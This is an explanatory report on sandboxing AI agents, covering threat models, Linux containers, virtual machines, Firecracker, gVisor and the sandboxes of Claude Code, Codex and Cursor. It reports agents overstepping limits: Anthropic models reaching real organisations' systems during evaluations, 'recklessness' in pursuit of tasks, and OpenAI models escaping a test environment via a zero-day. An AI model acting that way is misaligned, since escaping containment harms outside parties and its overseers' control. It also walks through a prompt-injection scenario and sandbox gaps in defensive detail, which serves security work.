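# Sandboxes and containers as a security control for AI agents with system access

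## What a sandbox is and why agents are given one

A sandbox is an enforced limit on what a program can read, change or contact on a computer. Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run untrusted code. Sandboxes are now also the usual way to confine an agent with system access, meaning an AI model whose output a computer executes as commands, file edits or network requests. People use such agents to write and test software, to manage calendars and office files and, in safety testing, to find out how well a model can break into a practice machine. This access makes the agent useful, but it also allows its errors to do direct damage. An agent that confuses two folder names may delete the wrong folder, rather than just write an incorrect sentence as a chatbot would.

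The model only produces text. An ordinary program, called the harness, passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Those actions run inside the sandbox.

### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a simple case in which a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness sends the model a list of messages containing the request, a description of the available tools and any relevant stored facts, such as the user's location. The model, which often runs on another company's servers, returns text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a forecast tool and the town. The harness parses that text, runs the tool, adds the output to the list and sends the longer list back. The model then returns a second request,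 to write the figures to a file. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.

When the harness runs a command, the computer starts a process, which is a running program with its own share of memory. A process can reach the disk or the network only by sending a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network access. To save the spreadsheet, the process makes a system call to open a file for writing. The kernel checks whether the process's user account has permission to write to that file, then either opens it or returns an error. To fetch the forecast, the process makes a different system call, which opens a network connection. The harness passes the result or error back to the model as text.

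The kernel normally checks whether the account making a system call has permission, not whether the task requires it. An agent started from a developer's own account can therefore read the developer's mail and saved passwords, even if its task is only to make a weather table. Administrator rights ("root" on Linux) increase the risk because the kernel skips most permission checks for that account, and a command can replace parts of the operating system. A sandbox adds a narrower check for one group of processes, such as limiting them to one folder or blocking network access. The host is the machine that runs the sandbox and that the sandbox should protect.

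### What counts as enforcement

Developers also steer agents by other means, and it is easy to mistake these for a sandbox.

A common way to restrict an agent is with a written instruction, such as "stay inside the project folder", or a statement, such as "you have no internet access". Both are text in the model's list of messages. They change which actions the model is likely to request, but not which ones the kernel will allow. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep some of their security guidance in text files like this. Later text can override that guidance, because it works only if the model follows it.

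A request for human approval comes closer. The harness shows a person the command and waits for agreement before running it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls such a rule a "prescript", which discourages abuse by requiring human judgment before access. But this limit depends on the person's attention, which fades. Pirch and colleagues point to approval fatigue and to users' habit of granting far more access than a program needs. An approved command also runs with all the access its process has, including access the person did not consider. A harness can have either approval or sandboxing without the other, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists them as separate features of *Inspect*, its open-source framework for evaluating models.

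Training changes what a model tries to do most of the time, while a sandbox determines what happens when the model tries something it was trained not to do. Pirch and colleagues consider it infeasible, for the foreseeable future, to make models resist manipulation reliably, so they treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system treats its users. Training still matters in a sandbox designed on that assumption, because it also shapes how an agent uses its legitimate access. For example, a sandbox that lets an agent edit a file permits sabotage as well as repairs.

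Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude models were told in the prompt for several evaluations that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and the models reached the systems of real organisations. On the definition above, those machines had no sandbox as far as the internet was concerned, because the sentence in the prompt blocked nothing. Anthropic describes the route as an open path, meaning a way out that someone left by mistake. This differs from an escape, which means crossing a boundary by defeating the mechanism that enforces it.

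The false sentence probably did harm of its own, since the models mistook real systems for simulated parts of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Better wording may improve the model's conduct, but evaluators still need to verify the isolation to know whether there is a sandbox.

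### Three threats

Whether a limit is strong enough depends on who is trying to break it. Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting, from whom, and what that party can do. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force that much of the field still draws on, recommended defining the threats first and then designing a system that can be shown to withstand them. For agents with system access, three threats matter most, and they require rather different sandboxes.

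The mildest case is an honest mistake, such as when the agent misreads a path or deletes files that somebody still needs. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern in its own testing. To protect against mistakes, a sandbox has to keep valuable things out of the reach of ordinary commands. It does not have to withstand a search for flaws, because an agent that hits a restriction by accident gets an error message and usually does something else. Anderson found that the designers of commercial operating systems in 1972 had assumed any violation would be accidental, and that their controls failed against deliberate attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise held that a safeguard against slips has little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass it. A long run without accidents is therefore weak evidence of how a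 sandbox would perform against an adversary.

Prompt injection introduces such an adversary. Agents read web pages, emails, documents and add-ons written by strangers, and this text enters the same list of messages as the user's request. An attacker can hide instructions in it that the model may follow. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text this way. They assume an attacker who has no direct access to the host but knows the agent's source code and default configuration, which is reasonable for software that anyone can download. Such an attacker often wants something already inside the sandbox, such as a customer list or a password, and may have no interest in damaging the host. Even a sandbox that shields the host perfectly doesn't protect the company's passwords from this attacker if it holds them and allows connections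 to any address. The sandbox must therefore also control egress, the network traffic that leaves it, and its owner must think about what to put inside.

In the last case, nobody outside is involved, and the agent goes beyond its remit because that looks like a way to finish the job. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview had already recorded a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. After the July incidents, the company called the behaviour recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. According to Anthropic, cybersecurity evaluations bring out this behaviour because they reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, evaluators run them many thousands of times, and agents tend to look for another way to complete a task that is impossible as set.

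Because agents run many times, a gap in the sandbox that only one run in a thousand would find becomes a real risk, and an agent searching for it can write and run its own programs. In engineering terms, this is an attack from the inside, even if the agent means no harm. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute still described models attacking their sandboxes as something to prepare for. By July 2026 OpenAI's models had left an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. *Sandboxing*, the institute's current documentation, warns users not to rely on withholding administrator rights inside a container, since a capable model may obtain them.

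### Older work on the same problem

Sandboxing predates AI agents. In the early 1970s, several users had to share one expensive computer, and researchers asked how to let a person run a program without having to trust it.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. Existing methods could already keep the service from accessing the customer's other files. Lampson asked how to stop the service from giving its owner the data it had legitimately received, which he called the confinement problem. He proposed total isolation as a solution, meaning that the confined program may not call any other program. But he considered this impractical, because a program that can't even call the operating system can do very little.

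The workable version of the rule exempts programs the customer trusts, such as the operating system. If a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. An agent's sandbox must therefore confine every helper the agent starts, including any tools started by its commands.

Lampson then listed three kinds of channel through which data could still leak. Storage channels are files and similar places that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels exist for a good reason but can carry extra information. In Lampson's example, the service encodes a few bits of the customer's data in the figures on the bill. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, as when a program makes the whole machine slower or faster in a pattern that another program can measure. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately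 complex system, and he suggested that a customer might settle for a cap on how much can leak. Legitimate channels are the troublesome ones for agents, because an agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email. This report calls such cases permitted access, meaning access granted on purpose that the agent may then use for something outside the task.

Anderson's contribution was a standard for the mechanism that does the enforcing. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on one machine, so the report assumed a malicious user who already has a valid account and can write programs. Its answer is the reference monitor, the idea that something checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

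- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the supervisor program that handled users' input and output ran mostly with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the mechanism made the mechanism far too large to verify, because the supervisor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded already, which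 showed that the system was not safe from tampering.

The same questions are difficult for today's agents. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested enforce their limits on file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. An attacker who gains control of the component that reads untrusted text therefore has the same privileges as the component that should stop them. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* places the reference monitor in the operating system, where it authorises system calls, and most sandboxes enforce their limits there too. This helps with tampering and skipped checks but not with size, because a modern kernel is far larger than the program Anderson thought too big to check.

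Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience with such systems into eight design principles:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, because normal use will not reveal an unwanted path and somebody has to find it by inspection.
- Fail-safe defaults: start from no access and add permissions. A mistake then causes a refusal, which people notice, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years.
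- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- Open design: do not depend on attackers' ignorance of how the protection works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, and give them to different parties.
- Least privilege: give each program only the access its task needs.
- Least common mechanism: share as little as possible between users, since every shared part is a potential path from one to another.
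- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of routine.

They offered these as warnings, and a design that breaks one may still be sound if somebody has carefully examined the reason. They also explained that security is hard to prove because it is a negative requirement. Showing that a system prevents all unauthorised use requires showing that every possible threat has been considered. Anderson had made a similar point about hired attackers. They may reveal a flaw by getting in, but if they fail, the owner still does not know whether the system is secure.

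### The Inspect toolkit and its three axes

The UK AI Security Institute published a set of sandboxing tools for Inspect in August 2025, and has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt them. One tool runs an agent's commands in containers, which are groups of processes that share a machine's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. Another manages large numbers of containers. A third, for high-risk tests, uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each have their own kernel.

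*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the harness, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox, as does the model. Inspect sends in only the commands that the model requests, and nothing starts inside unless Inspect starts it. This design also lets testers keep the credentials for the model's service outside the sandbox, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do, and swap a weak sandbox for a strong one without rebuilding the rest. One channel has to stay open to return the output of each command. The institute acknowledges that an agent might someday craft output to attack Inspect's code, and says it is working on mitigations.

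The accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host or compromising it. Network isolation controls what the model can contact, including the internet.

The scheme stops people from calling a sandbox simply "strong" or "weak". In the July case at Anthropic, no model had to break out of its machine. The failure was on the network axis, so a tougher virtual machine would not have helped. The axes also interact. According to the UK AI Security Institute, tools in Inspect run outside the sandbox, except for work they request through the sandbox interface. A web search tool keeps its connection even when the container has none, so a choice on the tooling axis can undo a restriction on the network axis. Testers therefore cannot assume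 that all of an agent's actions pass through the sandbox. They can check by listing every tool and establishing where each one runs.

Inspect's defaults mostly follow Saltzer and Schroeder. The container configuration it generates has no network access, and Inspect blocks containers from writing to the host's folders unless the tester explicitly overrides this. But a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and the container software allows outbound internet access by default. A tester who only meant to change a memory limit can therefore connect the agent to the internet without seeing an error message. Testers can catch this by checking the connection from inside the sandbox before the run.

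METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two levels of sandbox isolation on its evaluation platform. Every sandbox starts with no internet access and cannot reach other evaluations. At the strict level, the sandbox runs without special privileges, on software that keeps it away from the shared kernel, and can reach only what the evaluation's configuration allows. The standard level, which applies unless the platform's operator or the evaluator chooses otherwise, usually means an ordinary container, and the task sets its own network access.

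## How containers restrict an agent

The ordinary container that METR's standard level usually provides is a set of restrictions, not a single feature of the Linux kernel. The kernel has separate mechanisms that each limit one thing about a process, and container software such as Docker applies them when it starts a program. An agent's commands then run as normal processes on the host's kernel. Containers can differ greatly in strength, depending on which mechanisms are on and how strict their rules are.

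### The mechanisms

Namespaces limit what a process can see. According to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, a namespace gives the processes inside it what appears to be their own separate copy of a machine-wide resource. Linux has eight types. A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own tree of files, a process-ID namespace gives it its own list of running programs, and a network namespace gives it its own network devices and ports. The other five cover user and group IDs, host names, clocks, some kinds of messaging between processes, and the control groups described next. A process generally cannot name anything outside its namespaces, so it cannot request it from the kernel.

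Control groups let the kernel track and cap the memory, processor time and disk traffic used by a group of processes. They stop one container from using up the resources that the rest of the machine needs, but Docker points out that they don't stop it from accessing another container's data.

Traditionally, a Linux process had either all the powers of root or none of them. Linux now splits those powers into separate rights, called capabilities, such as the right to open a low-numbered network port, attach a file system or load new code into the kernel. Docker gives a container only a few of these by default, so a process that becomes root inside a container normally has far less power than root on the host. Docker warns that the default set may still isolate a container incompletely, either by itself or in combination with a kernel flaw.

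A process may be able to do damage without any administrator rights if there is a flaw in the code behind an obscure system call. Linux's seccomp feature can filter system calls, refusing chosen types before the kernel acts on them. Red Hat reported in documentation for an older release that Docker's default filter blocked 44 of more than 300 system calls, and that a stricter list would reduce compatibility with applications. The exact figure has probably changed, but a general-purpose filter has to leave most of the kernel's interface open. Engineers at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, found while building their own sandbox that a seccomp filter has no easy way to determine which file a call refers to (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Such a filter can block a type of call but is poorly suited to protecting one particular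 file.

Mandatory access rules can protect particular files. Under ordinary Linux permissions, a file's owner decides who may read it, and root can override that decision. The machine's administrator sets mandatory rules, and a confined process can't relax them even if it owns the file or runs as root. AppArmor implements such rules by listing the paths that a program may use. SELinux labels files and processes and specifies which labels may interact. Docker supplies a template for AppArmor, and Red Hat supplies SELinux policies for containers. Docker describes both as an extra safety net that overlaps greatly with capabilities. The overlap provides defence in depth, because a mandatory rule may still block an access that somebody allowed by mistake elsewhere.

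The last mechanism, the layered file system, provides a container's files. A container starts from an image, which is a stack of read-only layers holding, for example, a basic Linux system, a programming language and an application. Starting the container adds an empty writable layer on top. When a process changes a file from the image, the kernel copies the file into the top layer and changes only the copy. Many agents can therefore share one image without affecting each other's files, and deleting a container discards whatever its agent changed in the layers. But the layers hide nothing from the agent, so it can read a password that someone left in the image. A folder shared from the host is not part of the layers, so the agent's changes to it are made directly to the host's files.

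### Three attempts in a default container

Suppose an agent runs in a Docker container with default settings and no folders shared from the host. The developer who owns the host keeps a file of saved passwords in their home folder. A hidden instruction on a web page causes the model to try to read that file, fill the host's memory and contact a server on the internet.

To read the password file, the agent's command makes a system call with the file's path. The kernel looks for that path in the container's own tree of files, does not find it and returns an error. The mount namespace has stopped the attempt without the kernel checking the real file's permissions. This works only while the file is outside the container's tree. Docker can share any host directory with a container, even the whole disk, without limiting what the container may do to it. If the developer had shared the home folder,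 the path would exist and the kernel would go on to check permissions. By default, root inside a container is the same user as root on the host, so a command running as root would usually pass that check, and only a mandatory access rule might still refuse it.

Control groups can stop the second attempt, but only if someone has set a limit. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container has no limit by default and may take as much memory as the host's kernel will give it. When the host runs short, the kernel starts killing processes to free memory, and it may kill any process, including important ones outside the container. Docker makes its own background service less likely to be killed, but the risk remains. With a hard limit, the agent can use up only the memory allotted to its container.

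The third attempt, connecting to the internet, also succeeds. The container has its own network namespace, which keeps the agent away from the host's network devices. But Docker connects that namespace to a virtual switch on the host and, by default, forwards its traffic to the internet. To stop the connection, the owner must remove the container's network or filter its traffic, which is called egress control.

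A default container therefore blocks one of the three attempts. Capabilities and the system-call filter block unusual requests. They don't stop the other two attempts, because almost every program opens connections and requests memory. An agent can still do plenty of harm with common requests like these.

### Why the defaults are so open

The defaults make more sense given the problem containers were meant to solve. Programs often worked on a developer's machine and then failed on a server that had different versions of the supporting libraries. An image solved this by packaging a program with everything it needed except a kernel. Because containers share the host's kernel, a new one starts about as fast as an ordinary program and does not need memory for a second operating system.

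Resource sharing was the other motive. According to Docker, Linux namespaces reimplement ideas from OpenVZ, a system released in 2005 that divided one server among several customers. Work on control groups began in 2006. Docker stresses that they are useful on hosting platforms, where one misbehaving application should not slow down the others.

Isolation mattered in the design of containers, but the program inside was usually one that its owner wanted to run. A web application needs the network, and its owner would rather let it use spare memory than have it crash. Defaults that allow network access and set no memory limit suit that application, but they are a bad fit for an agent whose next command may come from a stranger's web page. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, such an agent would start with no network access and a fixed memory limit, and would get more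 access when a task required it.

### The shared kernel

Setting a memory limit, removing the network and sharing no folders counters all three attempts. The remaining weakness, which no setting can fix, is that all containers on a machine share its kernel, and that kernel enforces every restriction described above.

The kernel keeps a process's namespaces, capabilities and filters in its memory, which the process cannot normally access. But the process has to make system calls to do anything, and each call runs kernel code on input that the process has chosen. If a permitted call has a suitable flaw, the process may be able to alter the kernel's memory, including the entries that confine it. It can then reach the host and every other container on it, however well those containers are configured, whereas a badly chosen setting usually exposes only one container.

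The kernel is too large to analyze completely, as Anderson's standard requires, so nobody can rule out such a flaw. Docker notes that production systems have run the namespace code since 2008, which is some reassurance, but that code is only part of the kernel. Operators can reduce the risk by installing kernel updates promptly and not running an untrusted agent on the same machine as anything valuable. A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it its own kernel.

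### How far hardening narrows the gap

Hardening a container reduces how much kernel code an agent can reach and how much power it gains if it escapes. Docker recommends removing every capability the program does not need, running processes as an ordinary user and adding a system such as AppArmor or SELinux. A stricter system-call filter helps most when the task is narrow, because an agent that only edits text needs few kinds of call, while one that installs and tests arbitrary software may need nearly all of them.

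Without user namespaces, root in a container is also root on the host. User namespaces map container root to an ordinary host account, so a process that escapes does not have administrator rights on the host. Docker supports them but leaves them off by default. Rootless mode also runs Docker's background service under an ordinary account. That service otherwise runs as root and can give a container access to any part of the host. Docker says that only trusted users should control the service, which rules out giving an agent access to it.

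Rootless mode protects the operating system better than it protects the user. If a developer runs rootless containers from their everyday account, a process that escapes the container can read the developer's mail and saved passwords without becoming root. Running the containers from a separate account that holds nothing valuable prevents this.

User namespaces limit the damage from an escape, but they can also make an escape more likely. The Linux man-pages state that since version 3.8 of the kernel, a process has needed no privilege to create one. Inside it, the process has administrator rights over that namespace's resources and can reach kernel code that was once open only to root. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has restricted user namespaces by default since its 24.04 release. Some agent sandboxes depend on them, so their makers tell users how to get round the restriction. OpenAI's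 *Sandbox* includes a setting that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic gives an AppArmor rule that is closer to least privilege because it exempts only the sandboxing program.

Limiting access to the setup phase can protect a system as much as adding restrictions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs each task in a container in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any passwords needed to install the software the agent will use. Before the agent starts in the second phase, the system removes the passwords and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, switches off internet access.

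Hardening a container leaves an agent fewer places to look for kernel flaws, but the agent still shares a kernel with everything else on the host. This matters most if the agent can find and exploit such flaws. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore directs users who require kernel-level separation to a dedicated virtual machine.

### Lighter sandboxes on personal computers

Many coding agents run on a developer's own laptop, where a container would hide the tools and files they are supposed to use. Betts and colleagues considered four options for sandboxing Cursor's agents on macOS. Containers would have limited the agents to Linux programs. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for its app store, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and a program the agent had written or altered could then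 have inherited the trust placed in Cursor. They chose the fourth, Seatbelt, which has been part of macOS since 2007. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but major applications such as Chrome still use it.

With Seatbelt, the harness starts a command under a profile, which is a list of rules about files and system calls. The operating system applies the profile only to the command and every process it starts.

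On Linux, a small program called bubblewrap does a similar job with namespaces, the same mechanism that containers use, but without images or a permanent background service. It can make the project folder writable and the rest of the disk read-only for a single command. Landlock, a newer kernel feature, lets an ordinary process permanently give up access to chosen files for itself and its descendants. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the Zed code editor all use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Cursor combines Landlock with a seccomp filter and a layered file system, because existing open-source tools could not handle its list of files the agent must ignore.

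macOS and Linux enforce file rules at different times. On macOS, Seatbelt checks a path when a process tries to use it. On Linux, the harness has to set up beforehand which parts of the disk the process can see, and Betts and colleagues report that finding and covering the ignored files is the slowest part of their Linux sandbox. Setting this up in advance can also leave gaps. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, confines a whole agent using these same mechanisms and blocks writes to certain risky files. According to Anthropic, the macOS version checks for those files at every write, while the Linux version lists them only at launch and does not cover a code repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to inspect what an unattended session has created.

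These sandboxes became popular largely because they reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. These figures measure convenience and are weak evidence of how well the sandboxes withstand attack. But fewer requests may improve security indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

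A process-level sandbox shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but it starts with the user's whole computer and takes access away. A container starts with an almost empty view of the machine, to which the owner adds folders. When Claude Code's sandbox is on with its default settings, a command can write only to the project folder and a few others, but it can read nearly the whole computer. Anthropic states that this includes files holding passwords and keys unless the user protects them, so the first attempt in the earlier example succeeds, whereas a default container hides the password file. The sandbox has one layer for files and one for the network, and neither caps memory. Unlike a default container, it stops the connection to an unknown server, at least until the harness gets approval for the new address.

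### What runs outside the sandbox

The word "sandboxed" in a product's description may apply to only some of the agent's actions. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default, and when a user turns it on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic lists what stays outside:

- The built-in tools for reading, editing and fetching web pages follow the harness's own permission rules. If a user bars sandboxed commands from reading a file, the built-in reading tool may still open it.
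- Local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give the agent more tools, run with the user's full access.
- Hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points in a session, also have full access.

Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. Users can exempt particular commands, and when a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode the user has chosen, a person or a second model may review that request, or it may go unreviewed. A rule that already allows the command also approves the second run. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can lead to an exception, because a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits. Users and administrators can turn off these retries.

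If the sandbox fails to start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. This is contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults, although an administrator can make the program exit instead. Anthropic suggests checking the sandbox by asking the agent to attempt something the sandbox should block. Commands that the user types directly into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so they do not test it.

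Codex's sandbox is on under the default permissions. It blocks network access for commands and limits writing to the current workspace. OpenAI says that the sandbox covers both the built-in file operations and the commands that Codex starts. Tools from connected apps and MCP servers have a separate approval system. OpenAI states that a destructive call always needs approval if the tool is labeled as destructive. This check depends on an accurate label, so someone still has to examine the tool before installing it. Web search has its own setting and by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so text from strangers can reach the model even when its commands have no network access.

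Even if a sandbox covers every command, a command might write a file in the project folder that another program later executes outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Version-control software, for example, can run scripts stored in a project whenever the developer saves a new version. Zed's default rules forbid the agent from writing to the folder that holds these scripts, and Codex makes the same folder read-only. Claude Code protects the scripts themselves and its own settings files, since a command that edited those settings might give the agent more access in the next session.

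Pirch and colleagues found a comparable gap in IronClaw, a general-purpose assistant built with security as a main goal. IronClaw confines the tools it calls directly, but not those it calls through an MCP server. They conclude that a sandbox works only if all relevant effects pass through it. NemoClaw, another agent they tested, avoids most of the problem by running entirely inside a sandbox.

Anthropic says that Claude Code's command sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs, and recommends running the whole program in the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. This puts the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks inside one boundary. The agent can still use any access the user permits, such as write access to a shared project folder.

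Running one sandbox inside another can be difficult because an ordinary container may block the namespace operations that bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case, which Anthropic advises using only if the outer container already provides enough isolation. OpenAI suggests that users instead rely on the container and turn off Codex's own sandbox. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the credentials Codex uses, and recommends this setup only for code the user trusts.

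## How virtual machines and user-space kernels restrict an agent

In a virtual machine (VM), the agent's commands send system calls to the VM's own guest kernel, so an agent that takes over this kernel controls only a simulated computer. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, achieves a similar effect with an ordinary program that handles most system calls in place of the host's kernel. Both still depend on the host, because a simulated disk or network card needs a real one to work.

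### Hardware virtualisation, step by step

A processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode and the kernel in a privileged one. Only privileged code can control a device directly or change which memory a program can access. A second kernel running in the same privileged mode would have power over the first, so processors that support virtualisation add another level. On Arm chips, programs run at level 0, the guest kernel at level 1 and the hypervisor at level 2 (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, *Airlock*, 2026). Intel and AMD chips have a separate guest mode with its own levels for programs and kernel.

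Memory also has an extra level of control. The guest kernel controls which part of the VM's memory each of its processes may use. The processor then translates every address a second time, using a table that only the hypervisor can change. If the host's memory is not in that table, the guest kernel cannot address it, even by changing its own settings.

On Linux the hypervisor usually has two parts. According to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), KVM turns the host's kernel into a hypervisor, and QEMU emulates the devices that the guest needs. QEMU is a virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host that sets up the VM and its emulated devices, such as the disk and network card.

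When an agent in a VM saves a spreadsheet, the data takes this route:

1. The agent's command makes a system call. The guest kernel checks permissions and works out where on the disk the data belongs, without involving the host's kernel.
2. The guest kernel writes a request into memory that it shares with the monitor, and adds the request's address and length to a queue. Many VMs use a standard called virtio for this exchange.
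3. The guest kernel signals the device. The processor suspends the guest and passes control to KVM, which alerts the monitor.
4. The monitor reads the request and makes its own system call to the host's kernel, which writes the data to the file or partition that serves as the guest's disk.
5. The monitor puts the result in the shared memory and signals the guest kernel, which lets the command continue.

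Calculations and most system calls stay inside the guest and run at nearly full speed. Disk and network traffic has to leave the guest, so the virtual machine monitor must process requests that a hostile agent may have written.

### What an agent must break to reach the host

In a VM, a kernel flaw that would let an agent escape a container gives it control of only the guest kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) treats the guest kernel as untrusted from the start, so it can offer every system call that programs want without weakening the boundary. A container's boundary gets weaker as its filter allows more calls, and the paper cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different ones.

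The agent needs another flaw to get from the guest to the host. The monitor, for example, might mishandle a malformed device request and let the agent run code in the monitor's process on the host. A flaw in KVM is worse, because KVM is part of the host's kernel. A program can also infer another's secrets without crossing the boundary, through processor side channels such as the timing of a shared cache. Agache and colleagues say that no single layer can stop all side-channel attacks. For shared servers, they recommend turning off hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one processor core at once, and not letting VMs share memory pages, among other measures.

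How much a VM improves on a container therefore depends on its monitor. QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code and requires up to 270 different system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu study that Agache and colleagues cite. KVM adds about 120,000 lines. A smaller monitor has less code that could contain a flaw, but even a small one is probably too large for Anderson to have considered it fully testable.

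A VM stops two of the three attempts the agent made in the default container. The agent can't read the developer's password file unless the owner shares the folder that holds it, and it can't use more memory than the owner allotted to the VM. It can still connect to the internet if the VM has a network card with a route out.

### Firecracker

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of customers' code on shared servers. Lambda at first gave each customer a VM and used containers to separate that customer's functions. Agache and colleagues disliked the compromise between security and compatibility, and found it hard to pack work efficiently into fixed-size VMs. Since 2018, Lambda has used Firecracker to give each function its own VM.

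Firecracker keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a monitor of about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It emulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU supports more than 40 devices. Firecracker can't boot Windows without major changes and doesn't support graphics processors, so it can't run some agents' tasks.

Firecracker doesn't share folders with the host. Agache and colleagues left this feature out for security, because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that sees only a raw disk can't send requests to the host's file-system code. The owner therefore has to copy a project into the VM and copy the results out. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a sandbox built on Firecracker, returns the agent's changes as a patch and checks each file before writing it to the real project. This step also gives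 the owner a chance to catch a file that another program would later run outside the sandbox.

A companion program, the jailer, confines the monitor. It uses the same features that confine containers: a separate file tree, namespaces, an account without special rights, and a filter that permits 24 system calls. An agent that took over the monitor would still be confined, much as it would be in a very strict container, and would need to exploit another flaw to control the host. But the jailer is optional, and the first version of Tracekit Box runs without it. Anyone relying on a product that uses Firecracker should check whether the jailer is on.

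### Kata Containers

Kata Containers runs containers inside a small VM, so operators can keep their existing images and management tools. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, each "pod" of related containers gets one VM. According to Red Hat, a management program inside the guest starts the containers and separates them with namespaces. To reach the host, an agent would have to get past the ordinary container restrictions and then the VM boundary. But containers in the same pod share a guest kernel, so two agents that must not affect each other need separate pods.

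The operator can choose QEMU, Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or Kata's own Dragonball as the monitor. Dragonball is the default in the newer version of Kata's software. The choice of monitor largely determines what the guest can reach. All except Firecracker can share folders with the host and pass physical devices through to the guest. Kata's documentation rates QEMU's isolation "good" and that of the others "excellent", but these are the project's own labels and are not based on a test.

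Kata Containers needs either a physical server or a cloud provider that permits nested virtualisation, meaning a VM inside a VM. Nesting is slow because only the outermost hypervisor can directly use the processor's virtualisation features, so control passes through it and back each time the inner guest needs its own hypervisor. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which nesting cut the throughput of programs with heavy disk or network use by a factor of up to 4.3. Start-up took 114% longer than on a physical server.

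### gVisor

gVisor can run without hardware virtualisation. Its main component, the Sentry, is a kernel written as an ordinary program, and each sandbox has its own. When the agent's command makes a system call, gVisor redirects it to the Sentry, which does the work itself where it can. A second component, the Gofer, passes requests for files to the host. Where hardware virtualisation is available, gVisor can use KVM instead, which makes the switch between a program and the Sentry cheaper.

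An agent that finds a flaw in the Sentry still has to attack the host's kernel through the smaller set of system calls that gVisor needs. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) and *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) both rate gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because some of the agent's requests still reach the host's kernel. Both papers base this on the systems' design, not on a count of actual escapes.

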